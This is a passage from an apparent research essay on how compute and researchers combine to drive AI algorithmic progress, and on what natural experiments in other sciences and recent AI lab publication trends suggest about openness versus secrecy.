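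They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, because a laboratory may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. This number is proportional to the company's research compute divided by the compute it used for training. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

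A simplified example shows how the same history can produce both answers. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper while pay and staff numbers stay the same, and a laboratory responds by using 100 times as much compute for research. Relative prices have changed tenfold and relative quantities a hundredfold, so σ is 2. But suppose the laboratory's training runs have also become 100 times larger. An experiment of a fixed size relative to those runs now costs 10 times as much, and the laboratory can afford exactly as many as before. The quantity of experiments hasn't changed despite the tenfold rise in their price, so σ is 0.

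Whitfill and Wu also tried several variations:

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using only pay differences linked to local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, which is a little generous. The main estimate is above 1, but the 0.89 estimate is below it and, with a standard error of 0.10, is hard to distinguish from 1, the Cobb-Douglas case. The figure for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below 1 too.

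The data also involve a lot of guesswork. DeepMind's accounts and OpenAI's early ones give reliable figures for pay, but most of the other pay figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company was using in a given year.

The biggest problem is that companies rarely disclose their research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one figure, from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption, so the second estimate "could be badly wrong".

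The assumption also makes it harder to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu argue that if the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change σ. But their figure for research compute is training compute divided by three, so adding training compute puts the same number on both sides of the equation. That would probably change σ even if the raw-compute version were right.

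### What the research budget pays for

Investor documents put OpenAI's 2024 training compute at $3 billion and its research compute at $1 billion, but the documents spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI guesses that the full research cost was $2 billion. Because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates research from training, Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute.

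It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it used the likely number of chips, training time and rental prices. For the others, such as GPT-4o, it estimated the number of operations and converted that into a cost. These runs cost about $500 million in total. The remaining 90% of the spending went to other work, including experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

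Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts before listing on the stock market. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations performed than of the spending, because they tend to use chips less efficiently when jobs fail or chips sit idle between runs.

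Whitfill and Wu took their training figures from released models, so by Epoch AI's estimate they should have multiplied by about nine instead of dividing by three. This needn't affect σ, because their method uses only changes within each company, so a ratio that is always wrong by the same factor doesn't alter the result.

If the ratio changed over time, the estimates could be very different. In the example above, if the laboratory's research compute had grown only 10-fold while its training runs grew 100-fold, both calculations would give a σ of exactly 1. The real ratio may have moved in this direction, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If it did, both estimates are too extreme and the true σ is closer to 1, the Cobb-Douglas case.

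Denain and Wu also suggest that companies behind the frontier could learn from the leaders' results and skip many experiments. Openness would then save compute as well as researchers' time. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't clearly fit it, and three companies are too few to test it.

### Returns to hiring alone

The returns to research (r) measure what a laboratory would gain by doubling people and compute together. Ho and Whitfill calculate the gain from people alone by assuming a Cobb-Douglas function and multiplying r by labour's share of research spending, which is about one-third.

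Their correction therefore divides every estimate by three:

- For language models, using OpenAI's staff and compute, r falls from 0.96 to 0.32.
- For language models, using papers, it falls from 1.89 to 0.63.
- For computer vision, using papers, it falls from 1.26 to 0.42.

With the highest of these figures, doubling the number of researchers would eventually make algorithms about 1.55 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times if compute doubled too. The returns to labour alone are below 1 in all three cases, which matters for whether AI researchers could keep speeding up progress without more chips.

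The size of the correction depends on compute's share. Ho and Whitfill's range of 59% to 75% means dividing by 2.4 to 4. Anthropic's budget suggests a similar share. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. Even if all the rest had gone to research staff, compute would have made up 59% of the research budget, not counting any pay in stock.

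A shortage of chips would make compute worth more than its share of spending, but a shortage of good researchers, or of time to train them, would likewise make extra staff worth more than their share. OpenAI's spending shares are also a doubtful guide to papers, since most academics have far fewer chips than OpenAI.

### Is there a ceiling?

Under Cobb-Douglas, each additional researcher adds less than the one before, but total research effort has no upper limit. Epoch AI has argued that a limit is likely. Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), sets out Epoch AI's argument and explains why he doubts it. The dispute is about huge numbers of AI systems doing research, but the same equation applies to human researchers.

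Epoch AI assumes that insight and experiments are complements, since researchers have to try ideas to see whether they work. There is no good estimate of how strongly this holds in AI, so Epoch borrows one from American manufacturing, where a 2014 study put σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, at 0.7. Davidson calculates that unlimited labour could make software progress at most about six times faster if that figure also applied to AI research and people and compute were equally important today. Ideas would also keep getting harder to find, so even that pace would not last.

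Davidson objects first to taking σ from manufacturing. AI researchers can run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make their code more efficient, whereas a washing-machine factory gains little from better planning. Estimates of σ from other industries, which he puts at roughly 0.45 to 0.87, imply maximum speeds of 2 to 100 times today's. He finds anything below 10 times implausible. Studies also tend to find higher values of σ over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize around their abundant inputs.

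He is also sceptical of the equation itself. Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but the argument extends the curve by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also cover only the number of workers, not their ability. Eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best at their company rather than the median, and their median answer was six times.

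Davidson also argues that researchers need compute only because it lets them run experiments. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments every year. This doesn't help if only near-frontier experiments are informative, because better algorithms also make frontier models more capable. But he points out that training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips for a decade, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

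This historical argument has two weaknesses. The leading companies may have kept up their near-frontier experiments even as the worldwide total fell. Much of the measured progress also came from using older ideas at larger scale, which could hide a slowdown in finding new ones.

Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Even at 0.83, progress could become about 30 times faster before reaching a ceiling. The exact value of σ would make little difference until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. No company could hire that many people, so the ceiling would hardly matter for human researchers.

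A thought experiment makes a low ceiling on what extra research labour can achieve without more computing power seem less plausible. Suppose a company had all of OpenAI's chips, but its employees thought ten times more slowly than ordinary people and its best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. It would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI, perhaps ten times more slowly. A second company might have the same chips, but employees who think ten times faster than ordinary people and are all as good as OpenAI's best. For it to progress little faster than OpenAI, better labour would have to stop being useful at almost exactly the level of today's researchers, which would be a strange coincidence.

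A defender of the ceiling can reply that the slow company is short of labour, while the fast one would be short of experiments. Real laboratories pay enormous sums for talented people, and their researchers still ask for more compute, so both inputs are clearly useful today. The equation also allows the benefit of extra labour to shrink gradually. With a σ of 0.7, cutting labour to one-tenth would reduce research effort to about a quarter of its present level, while ten times the labour would raise it 2.4-fold.

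This reply works fairly well for moderate values of σ but not for values near zero. If people and experiments had to come in fixed proportions, the slow company would have no use for more chips. But it could at least use them to search through thousands of possible designs automatically, or to run all its existing experiments at a larger scale.

### Ideas that need large computers

Whether people can make up for a shortage of chips depends partly on whether small experiments reveal which ideas will work in large models. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted seven innovations into two classes. Compute-independent ones save about the same proportion of compute at any scale, while compute-dependent ones help mainly in large models. They estimated the savings from published results, then tested five of the innovations in models with about 50 million and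 110 million parameters:

| Innovation | Class | Published saving | 50 million | 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50× | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11× | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
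| FlashAttention | Independent | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |

A figure below 1 means the model needed more compute than it would have without the innovation. Sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones, made the smaller model much less efficient and the larger one only slightly less efficient. A researcher who tried it only in the smaller model might have abandoned it.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), who took part in this work, drew a stronger conclusion from it. He suggested that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gains, and that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest ones. If so, adding researchers without adding chips would yield only minor improvements.

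The evidence doesn't really show that ideas that are most valuable in large models have to be discovered in them. Such ideas may still be easy to discover in small models. For example, the largest model in the original Transformer paper took 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations to train, about a millionth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o. Sanderson and colleagues say that they classify innovations by where they pay off most, not by where somebody first found them.

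Their sample is also small and unusual. The Transformer and mixture of experts are among the largest advances of the period, and large advances are probably the easiest to notice in a small experiment. Ordinary improvements inside AI companies may be harder to predict from small runs. Multi-query attention is an odd example because it mainly reduces the memory needed to run a model, and engineers can calculate that saving on paper.

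The experiments only weakly support even the classification. Neither of the compute-dependent innovations tested improved efficiency at either model size, and the study didn't test the two with the largest published savings. Three supposedly compute-independent innovations together improved efficiency by a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one. With only two sizes and unfinished training runs, it is hard to say whether either trend would continue.

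Josephson's better point is that an experiment on a few hundred modern chips is tiny for a leading laboratory but beyond the reach of most independent researchers. Sanderson and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, describing how researchers usually test many ideas at small scale, try the ones that work at medium scale, and then put those that still work into larger experiments. Extra people can propose and test more ideas at the start, but without more chips they will have to compete to run the large experiments at the end.

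Researchers can ease the shortage of computing power by learning to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a laboratory can do a thousand times as many experiments with the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's model treats how well small experiments predict large ones as fixed. But finding better ways to extrapolate is itself a research problem, so the model's near-frontier estimate may miss one of the main ways researchers can replace compute.

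### Varying people and chips on purpose

Whitfill and Wu planned to run randomized trials to get a better estimate of σ. Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggested testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones, though only a few companies have enough chips to do this at the frontier.

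No such trial appears to have taken place. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues called the existing estimates of σ inconclusive and still listed results from randomized teams among the evidence they wanted.

A trial would have to vary the inputs a lot. If people and compute started out equally important, doubling a team's staff would raise its research effort by 47% with a σ of 2.58 and by 33% with a σ of 0.5. Differences in luck between teams could easily hide such a small gap. With ten times the staff, research effort would rise 4.6-fold and 1.8-fold respectively, a difference that would be much easier to detect.

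Few laboratories could hire enough people to make a team ten times larger for an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead, although the agents would need their own chips and the result might not apply to people. A short trial could also underestimate σ, because a team that suddenly has far more labour needs time to find good uses for it.

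## What natural experiments in other sciences show about sharing knowledge

The best evidence on openness comes from outside AI, because wars, patents and licensing agreements have sometimes opened or closed access to research suddenly. Economists call such an event a natural experiment when it affects some researchers but not similar ones, and they compare how much the two groups' work changed. Suppose the number of papers using a newly released tool rises by 20% while the number using a comparable tool falls by 10%. The estimated effect is an increase of a third (1.2 divided by 0.9), provided both counts would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

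### A war that divided science

The First World War split the world's scientists into two camps, the Allies and the German-led Central Powers. Foreign journals arrived very late, and international conferences stopped or included only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies the effects using papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930.

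After World War I began in 1914, the share of scientists' citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to research from home. Citations to the enemy camp's prewar work did not fall disproportionately. Scientists therefore probably cited less of the recent research because they didn't know about it, not because they refused to cite their enemies.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing fields that had relied on leading research from the other camp, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on research from home, such as American biology. The results imply that the biochemists' output of papers in top journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists in fields that had relied on the other camp also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that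 later appeared in patents.

The war could have reduced output in other ways, for instance by killing scientists or moving them into weapons research. But the result held when the researchers allowed for different trends in each field and camp, and when they left out chemists, who did most of the weapons work. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at a higher rate. However, the 30% is only a gap between two groups. The full loss could be larger, because biologists lost some foreign research too, or smaller, because they may have filled journal pages that biochemists left empty.

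The most important papers accounted for much of the lost output. Scientists who had relied on the most cited 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. The number of papers written also fell far more among the more productive half of scientists than among the less productive half, though the more productive half had been writing more to begin with.

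### Cheaper books and newly opened archives

In the opposite case, a government made existing knowledge cheaper. In 1942, the United States seized German-owned copyrights and let American publishers reprint German science books, at prices 25% lower on average. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2018) compared citations to these books by authors writing in English, most of whom lived in the United States, with those by authors writing in other languages. It made the same comparison for Swiss books, which stayed under copyright because Switzerland was neutral.

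English-language citations to the reprinted books rose by 67% relative to these comparisons. The increase was small in absolute terms, at 0.202 extra citations per book each year, or about one every five years, according to the American Economic Association. The number of patents that used knowledge from the books rose by 15%.

The benefit went mainly to scientists at less affluent institutions, whose libraries could now afford the books. It also came slowly. Library lending cards show that scientists began borrowing the books around 1946, and first loans peaked around 1955. American science changed a great deal over those years, so scientists might have turned to German topics for other reasons. Biasi and Moser used Swiss books on similar topics as a comparison to reduce this problem, but they could match books only on characteristics they could observe.

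More knowledge also means more to learn, which can lead researchers to specialize and work in larger teams. When the Soviet Union collapsed, a large amount of previously hidden mathematics became available in the West. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, compared branches of theoretical mathematics in which Soviet research had been strong with those in which it had been weak. After 1990, teams grew more in the branches where Soviet research had been strong, and mathematicians there became more specialized, as the burden of knowledge hypothesis predicts. However, Soviet mathematicians could also now travel and emigrate, so some teams may have grown because there were more co-authors to choose from.

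### Mice and genes

Biologists sometimes need particular laboratory mice, as well as published findings, to build on a discovery. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering such mice. One, Cre-lox, lets scientists switch a gene on or off in a particular tissue. The other produces "Onco" mice, which are prone to cancer. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers had to buy costly licences and report to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, negotiated agreements that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee.

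*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared 130 kinds of mice covered by the agreements with about 2,000 kinds made in other ways. Each kind has a paper describing its creation, which scientists normally cite when they use the mouse. Citations to the papers on the mice covered by the agreements rose by 30% relative to the others, with an increase of 22% in the first three years of the effect and 43% after that.

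Most of this increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior authors who had never cited the paper rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among earlier users was too small to distinguish from chance. The research also became more varied. In *Économie de la science*, a lecture on the study, Aghion (2016) reports a 26% rise in keywords that nobody had previously linked to a given mouse, and no rise in familiar ones.

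Aghion also describes a stricter test, which allows for the possibility that DuPont's mice were already on a different trend. In that test, citations rise by about 15% immediately and by a further 5% a year, so the increase would pass 30% within three years. A bigger concern is that some laboratories may have switched from the comparison mice to DuPont's. If so, part of the gap comes from research that moved between the two groups, and total research rose by less than 30%.

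Members of the Human Genome Project agreed to publish each stretch of DNA within 24 hours of reading it. Celera, a private company racing against them, sold access to its data. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that had always been public, and found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%. Celera relied on contracts rather than patents, so the case is weaker evidence about patents than people sometimes assume.

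Celera's control of a gene lasted only until the public project sequenced it, two years at most, but the harm persisted afterwards. The two sets of genes may not have been equally promising to begin with. NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* says each project reached some genes first because their sequencing methods differed, but nobody assigned the genes at random. The comparison also can't detect any benefit of the race itself, such as genes being sequenced sooner because Celera hoped to profit.

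Institutions can also widen access without any change in the law. Biological resource centres collect living material and distribute it to laboratories. As Iaria and colleagues note, Furman and Stern found in 2011 that scientists were more likely to use material in follow-on research once a centre held it. Any such comparison has to account for people being more likely to deposit material that others already want.

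### A contest with open and hidden code

Most of these studies measure how often researchers built on particular pieces of knowledge. They provide less evidence on whether a whole field progressed faster, or whether people would have worked as hard on the original discoveries if they had expected to share them. *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) addressed both questions with a randomized experiment on programmers.

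Researchers ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, a website that organizes programming competitions. The problem, from Harvard Medical School, was to work out which gene segments made up each of 100,000 DNA sequences. Programmers submitted code, and an automatic test scored it for accuracy and speed. The researchers randomly divided the 733 people who signed up into three groups of similar skill.

In the late-disclosure group, competitors could see each other's scores but not their code. In the early-disclosure group, everyone could read every submission as soon as it arrived. The third group kept its code hidden for the first week and shared it in the second.

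Each group had $1,000 in prizes per week. With hidden code, all of it went to the five best solutions. With open code, half went to the five best solutions and half to the people whose earlier work the winners said they had used. The winners lost nothing by giving credit, but the original authors could not force them to give it.

| | Late disclosure | Hidden, then open | Early disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
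| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Early disclosure seems to have weakened incentives. When code was disclosed early, 14% of the group submitted anything, compared with 19% when it stayed hidden. Boudreau and Lakhani call this difference significant, though in a simple comparison of the two percentages, a gap this large would occur by chance about 11% of the time. There is firmer evidence that disclosure reduced effort, as active participants reported working an average of 10 hours with open code and 14 with hidden code. The number of submissions fell much more steeply, but it is a poor measure of effort because people who can see other programmers' code and its scores have less need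 to run their own tests.

The open group reached a best score of 100 with about 330 hours of work in total, while the hidden group reached 71 with about 650. These totals assume that people who didn't report their hours worked as long as those who did. Of the open group's 33 active members, 30 looked at other people's code, viewing an average of 34 submissions each. Their scores rose together as each improvement spread. But the open group's median score was no higher than the hidden group's, so only the better programmers did better.

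Early disclosure also narrowed the search. Three experts classified every submission by which of ten basic techniques it combined. The open group tried 30% fewer combinations, and its members concentrated on the ones that had already scored well. Part of the difference in combinations is due to fewer people making fewer submissions, but the average participant also tried fewer approaches, 1.67 compared with 1.96.

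The main weakness is that Boudreau and Lakhani ran only one contest under each rule. Everyone in the open group could copy the leader, so the top scores were not independent, and one unusually good idea could account for much of the group's advantage. The third group's best score, submissions and number of approaches all fell between those of the other two, which offers some reassurance. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that higher quality at lower cost "is not a generalizable finding". They put more weight on the trade-off, in which early disclosure encourages reuse but weakens incentives and reduces experimentation.

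### More variety with mice, less with code

Openness made research more varied in the mouse study but made the programmers' approaches less varied in the contest. The difference probably comes from what people shared and what they were trying to do with it. Scientists can use a mouse to study many diseases, and academics choose their own questions, so cheaper access brought in people with different interests. The programmers already had access to the contest and were all trying to raise the same score, so seeing a good solution gave them a reason to drop their own.

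Convergence is harmless if the leading approach is also the best one. Otherwise, a group may keep improving a design that can never be as good as one it has abandoned. Boudreau and Lakhani give the example of aircraft landing gear, where engineers pursued at least four different designs before settling on retractable wheels. They suggest that early disclosure suits problems where people already know roughly which approach will work, and late disclosure those where variety matters more.

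AI research includes both kinds of work. Training a slightly better model of a familiar design resembles the contest, while adapting a general-purpose model to a new subject resembles using the mice. There is no reason to expect openness to affect both in the same way.

### How far the results apply to AI

AI researchers can usually test a new idea much faster than biologists can. Scientists took years to make full use of the reprinted books and the mice, but a programmer can download a new training method and try it on a small model within days. The benefits of sharing should therefore arrive sooner in AI, and a delay of a given length should do more harm. If algorithmic efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, a laboratory that used two-year-old methods and didn't rediscover any newer ones would need roughly six times as much computing power as one using the latest methods to get the same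 results.

Copying is also almost free, so AI researchers have easier access to published work than users of a 1940s library did. But one mechanism in these studies, making papers cheaper to read, has little left to offer AI because anyone with an internet connection can already read a published AI paper. Iaria and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to access today is finding the important work among millions of papers. Their wartime results suggest that access to the very best work matters most. If so, secrecy at a few leading laboratories could do more harm than secrecy at many ordinary ones.

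When a discovery is easy to copy, competitors can also take it more easily without paying for it. The contest suggests that this reduces effort, but the evidence from biology is more encouraging. In the published version of the mouse study, Murray and colleagues found that openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. More than a thousand scientists accepted the Genome Project's 24-hour rule in return for guaranteed funding. Grants and academic reputation can evidently replace some of the reward a discoverer gives up. It is much less clear what would replace it for a company that has spent billions of dollars of investors' money on research.

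The shortage of computing power is probably the biggest difference from the contest, where an ordinary computer was enough. Biasi and Moser found that a given cut in a book's price raised citations 88% more in mathematics than in chemistry. A mathematician with a book can start work immediately, while a chemist still needs a laboratory. Research on frontier AI models is like chemistry in this respect, so openness will bring in fewer newcomers there than in AI work that needs only a few chips.

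The same shortage makes sharing more valuable for laboratories that do have chips, because sharing prevents duplicated experiments. If each submission in the contest had been a training run costing $100,000, the group with hidden code would have spent $31.9 million, while the group with open code would have spent $9.9 million and got a better result.

But settling on one approach too early is also more dangerous when experiments are expensive. In the contest, trying a neglected approach took a few hours. Some AI methods look useless in small models and help only in large ones, as sparse attention seems to. If every laboratory can see that a method has failed in small tests, none of them may want to pay for the large run that would show its value. Laboratories working in secret would waste more computing power repeating each other's experiments, but one of them might be stubborn enough to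 try the large run anyway.

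## Preprints, publication and secrecy in AI

AI researchers usually publish a new result first as a preprint on arXiv, a free online archive. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire recounts in *Research paper overload* (2026) that physicists started the archive in 1991 and that mathematicians and computer scientists gradually joined them. Volunteer moderators check submissions but don't review them in depth, so most papers appear within a few days. Conference reviewers take several months longer, and by then other laboratories may already be using the method.

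Google researchers posted the Transformer paper on 12 June 2017 and presented it at a conference that December. In June 2018 OpenAI released its first GPT model, a Transformer trained first on thousands of books and then on particular tasks. Four months later Google published BERT, which used the same two-stage approach and beat GPT on standard tests. Each company had built on its rival's paper within about a year. If algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, a lab that waited six months for the conference version of every paper would need about 1.6 times as much compute to get the same results as one that read the preprints.

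### Three techniques and who published them

By 2015, researchers could build networks with dozens of layers, but adding more eventually made performance worse, even on the training images. In December 2015, Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft published a remedy, the residual connection. They added the input of each block of layers to its output, so the block only had to learn a correction. This let them train a network with 152 layers. Researchers at a Swiss institute had published a similar design with adjustable gates seven months earlier. The Transformer has a residual connection around each of its main steps, and so do the GPT models and their published successors.

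The Transformer's central mechanism, attention, came from universities. In 2014 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, working in Germany and Canada, let a translation program give more weight to the most relevant words of the original sentence. In 2017 Google researchers showed that a network could rely almost entirely on attention, without the word-by-word processing that made LSTMs slow to train.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning took decades to develop. Ronald Williams of Northeastern University published one of the basic learning rules in 1992. In 2022 researchers at Stanford and Google had a language model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer and trained the model on them. OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning but did not publish the method. In January 2025 DeepSeek,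 a Chinese company, published a working method along with its R1 model.

In DeepSeek's method, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program checks each one. An answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of 16 answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This training raised the model's average score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students from 15.6% to 71%. Within days, a group at Berkeley reproduced the effect in a small model, on a number game, for about $30.

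### Where the important techniques came from

These three histories could be unusual, but two studies have traced larger sets of techniques. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) looked for the first paper on each of 26 techniques and checked which of the ten largest well-documented language models used them. Google, counted separately from DeepMind, had introduced 14 of the techniques, OpenAI five and Meta three. The ten models used Google's techniques 55 times, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times.

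OpenAI built none of those ten models, so all 19 uses of its techniques were by other companies. Google's main laboratories built only one, which could account for at most 14 of the 55 uses. By this count, most of the benefit of these discoveries went to companies that had not made them.

The study can't show how much universities contributed, because it left out techniques whose authors were all academics, such as the widely used optimizer Adam. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) did include academic work. It catalogued 36 techniques used in the first stage of training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Of the six it gives as examples, which are not a random sample, four came mainly from universities, including FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, from Stanford. For DeepSeek-V3, 5 of the 17 techniques were DeepSeek's own,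 and that share may be too high because developers cite their own work more readily.

Many of these discoveries needed little computing power. Barnett calculates that about half of the techniques would still have been possible if nobody had more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. But the compute used for such papers has grown about 2.5-fold a year, which makes it harder for universities to keep contributing. His figures leave out failed experiments and everything that closed laboratories have never described.

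*Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) found that more than half of the references in industry papers on language processing were to academic work throughout the years 2000 to 2022. The share has fallen since 2013, however, when deep learning took off. Papers that mentioned specialized hardware cited academics less than other papers did. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also reports that research funded by large technology companies is more insular than other AI research. But researchers cite papers for many reasons, and a company doesn't have to cite anything when it puts a method into a product.

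According to Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), the share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, while industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. If a few companies stop publishing, the number of papers may hardly change, but most of what people learn about training the largest models will go unpublished.

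### The turn to secrecy

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its architecture and the mix of text it was trained on. The company's GPT-4 technical report, in March 2023, withheld all of these, along with the hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share so much in the past.

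Google DeepMind kept publishing for longer, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its rules on publishing research. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

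Besides restricting papers on methods, DeepMind held back work that made Google's models look weak or exposed flaws in OpenAI's, according to researchers cited in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Such papers would have helped other researchers see which approaches had failed, even if they might not have helped a rival train a better model.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much developers disclose about their models. The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. The questions and the set of companies changed between editions, so part of the latest fall may come from a harder test. The index also covers subjects such as working conditions and effects on users, which have little to do with sharing research. But companies scored particularly badly on training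 data and compute, which other researchers most need to know about.

*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) found that Google ranked first or second among institutions publishing on language models every year from 2019 to 2023. By 2024, universities such as Tsinghua had overtaken it. The study attributes this to growing strength in academia, but the rankings would also have shifted this way if companies had published less.

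By 2026 the laboratories were also concerned about what others might publish about them. In October, Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) cited Reuters as reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over outside evaluators' publications because they were worried about trade secrets. OpenAI's terms also forbid ChatGPT users from using many kinds of reverse engineering to try to uncover its secrets, according to a legal article quoted in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026).

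Some people outside the AI companies want more secrecy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that governments and developers may need to restrict the publication of high-risk algorithmic insights, because they could let malicious people train powerful models with fewer resources. The same insights would also help university groups with few chips, so a restriction would be hard to limit to dangerous users.

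### Did progress slow down?

There is little sign that algorithmic progress slowed after 2023, although one might expect a slowdown if openness matters a great deal. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that growth in compute had sped up but found no speedup or slowdown in algorithmic improvement, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. However, its data end in 2023, so they mostly describe the period of open publishing. Estimates that include later years tend to be higher. Anson Ho's guess, for example, is about 10-fold a year.

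This is only weak evidence that secrecy did no harm, because research effort was growing so fast. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, the combined growth of OpenAI's staff and compute doubled its research effort about every seven months. Suppose the rest of the field was growing at the same pace, and secrecy harmed progress as much as suddenly losing half of all research effort. Effort would have returned to its old level in seven months. Progress would have been seven months behind where it could have been, but the delay might not be noticeable in yearly figures.

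The range of estimates for language models is also so wide that even a halving of the growth rate could go unnoticed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured the extra gains that older methods bring in larger training runs, and these gains could also hide a fall in the number of new ideas.

Secrecy also makes the measurements worse. Cottier and colleagues had to leave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 out of their count because so little information about their techniques was public. Outsiders can only estimate the training compute of most leading models, and a threefold error in that estimate causes a threefold error in measured efficiency.

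A better test would need a comparison group, as in the study of scientists cut off by the First World War. Researchers could compare progress in training large language models before and after 2023 with progress in branches of AI that have remained more open. But this would not isolate the effect of secrecy, because language models had become so valuable that companies both became secretive about them and put far more people and chips into them.

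### How long a secret lasts

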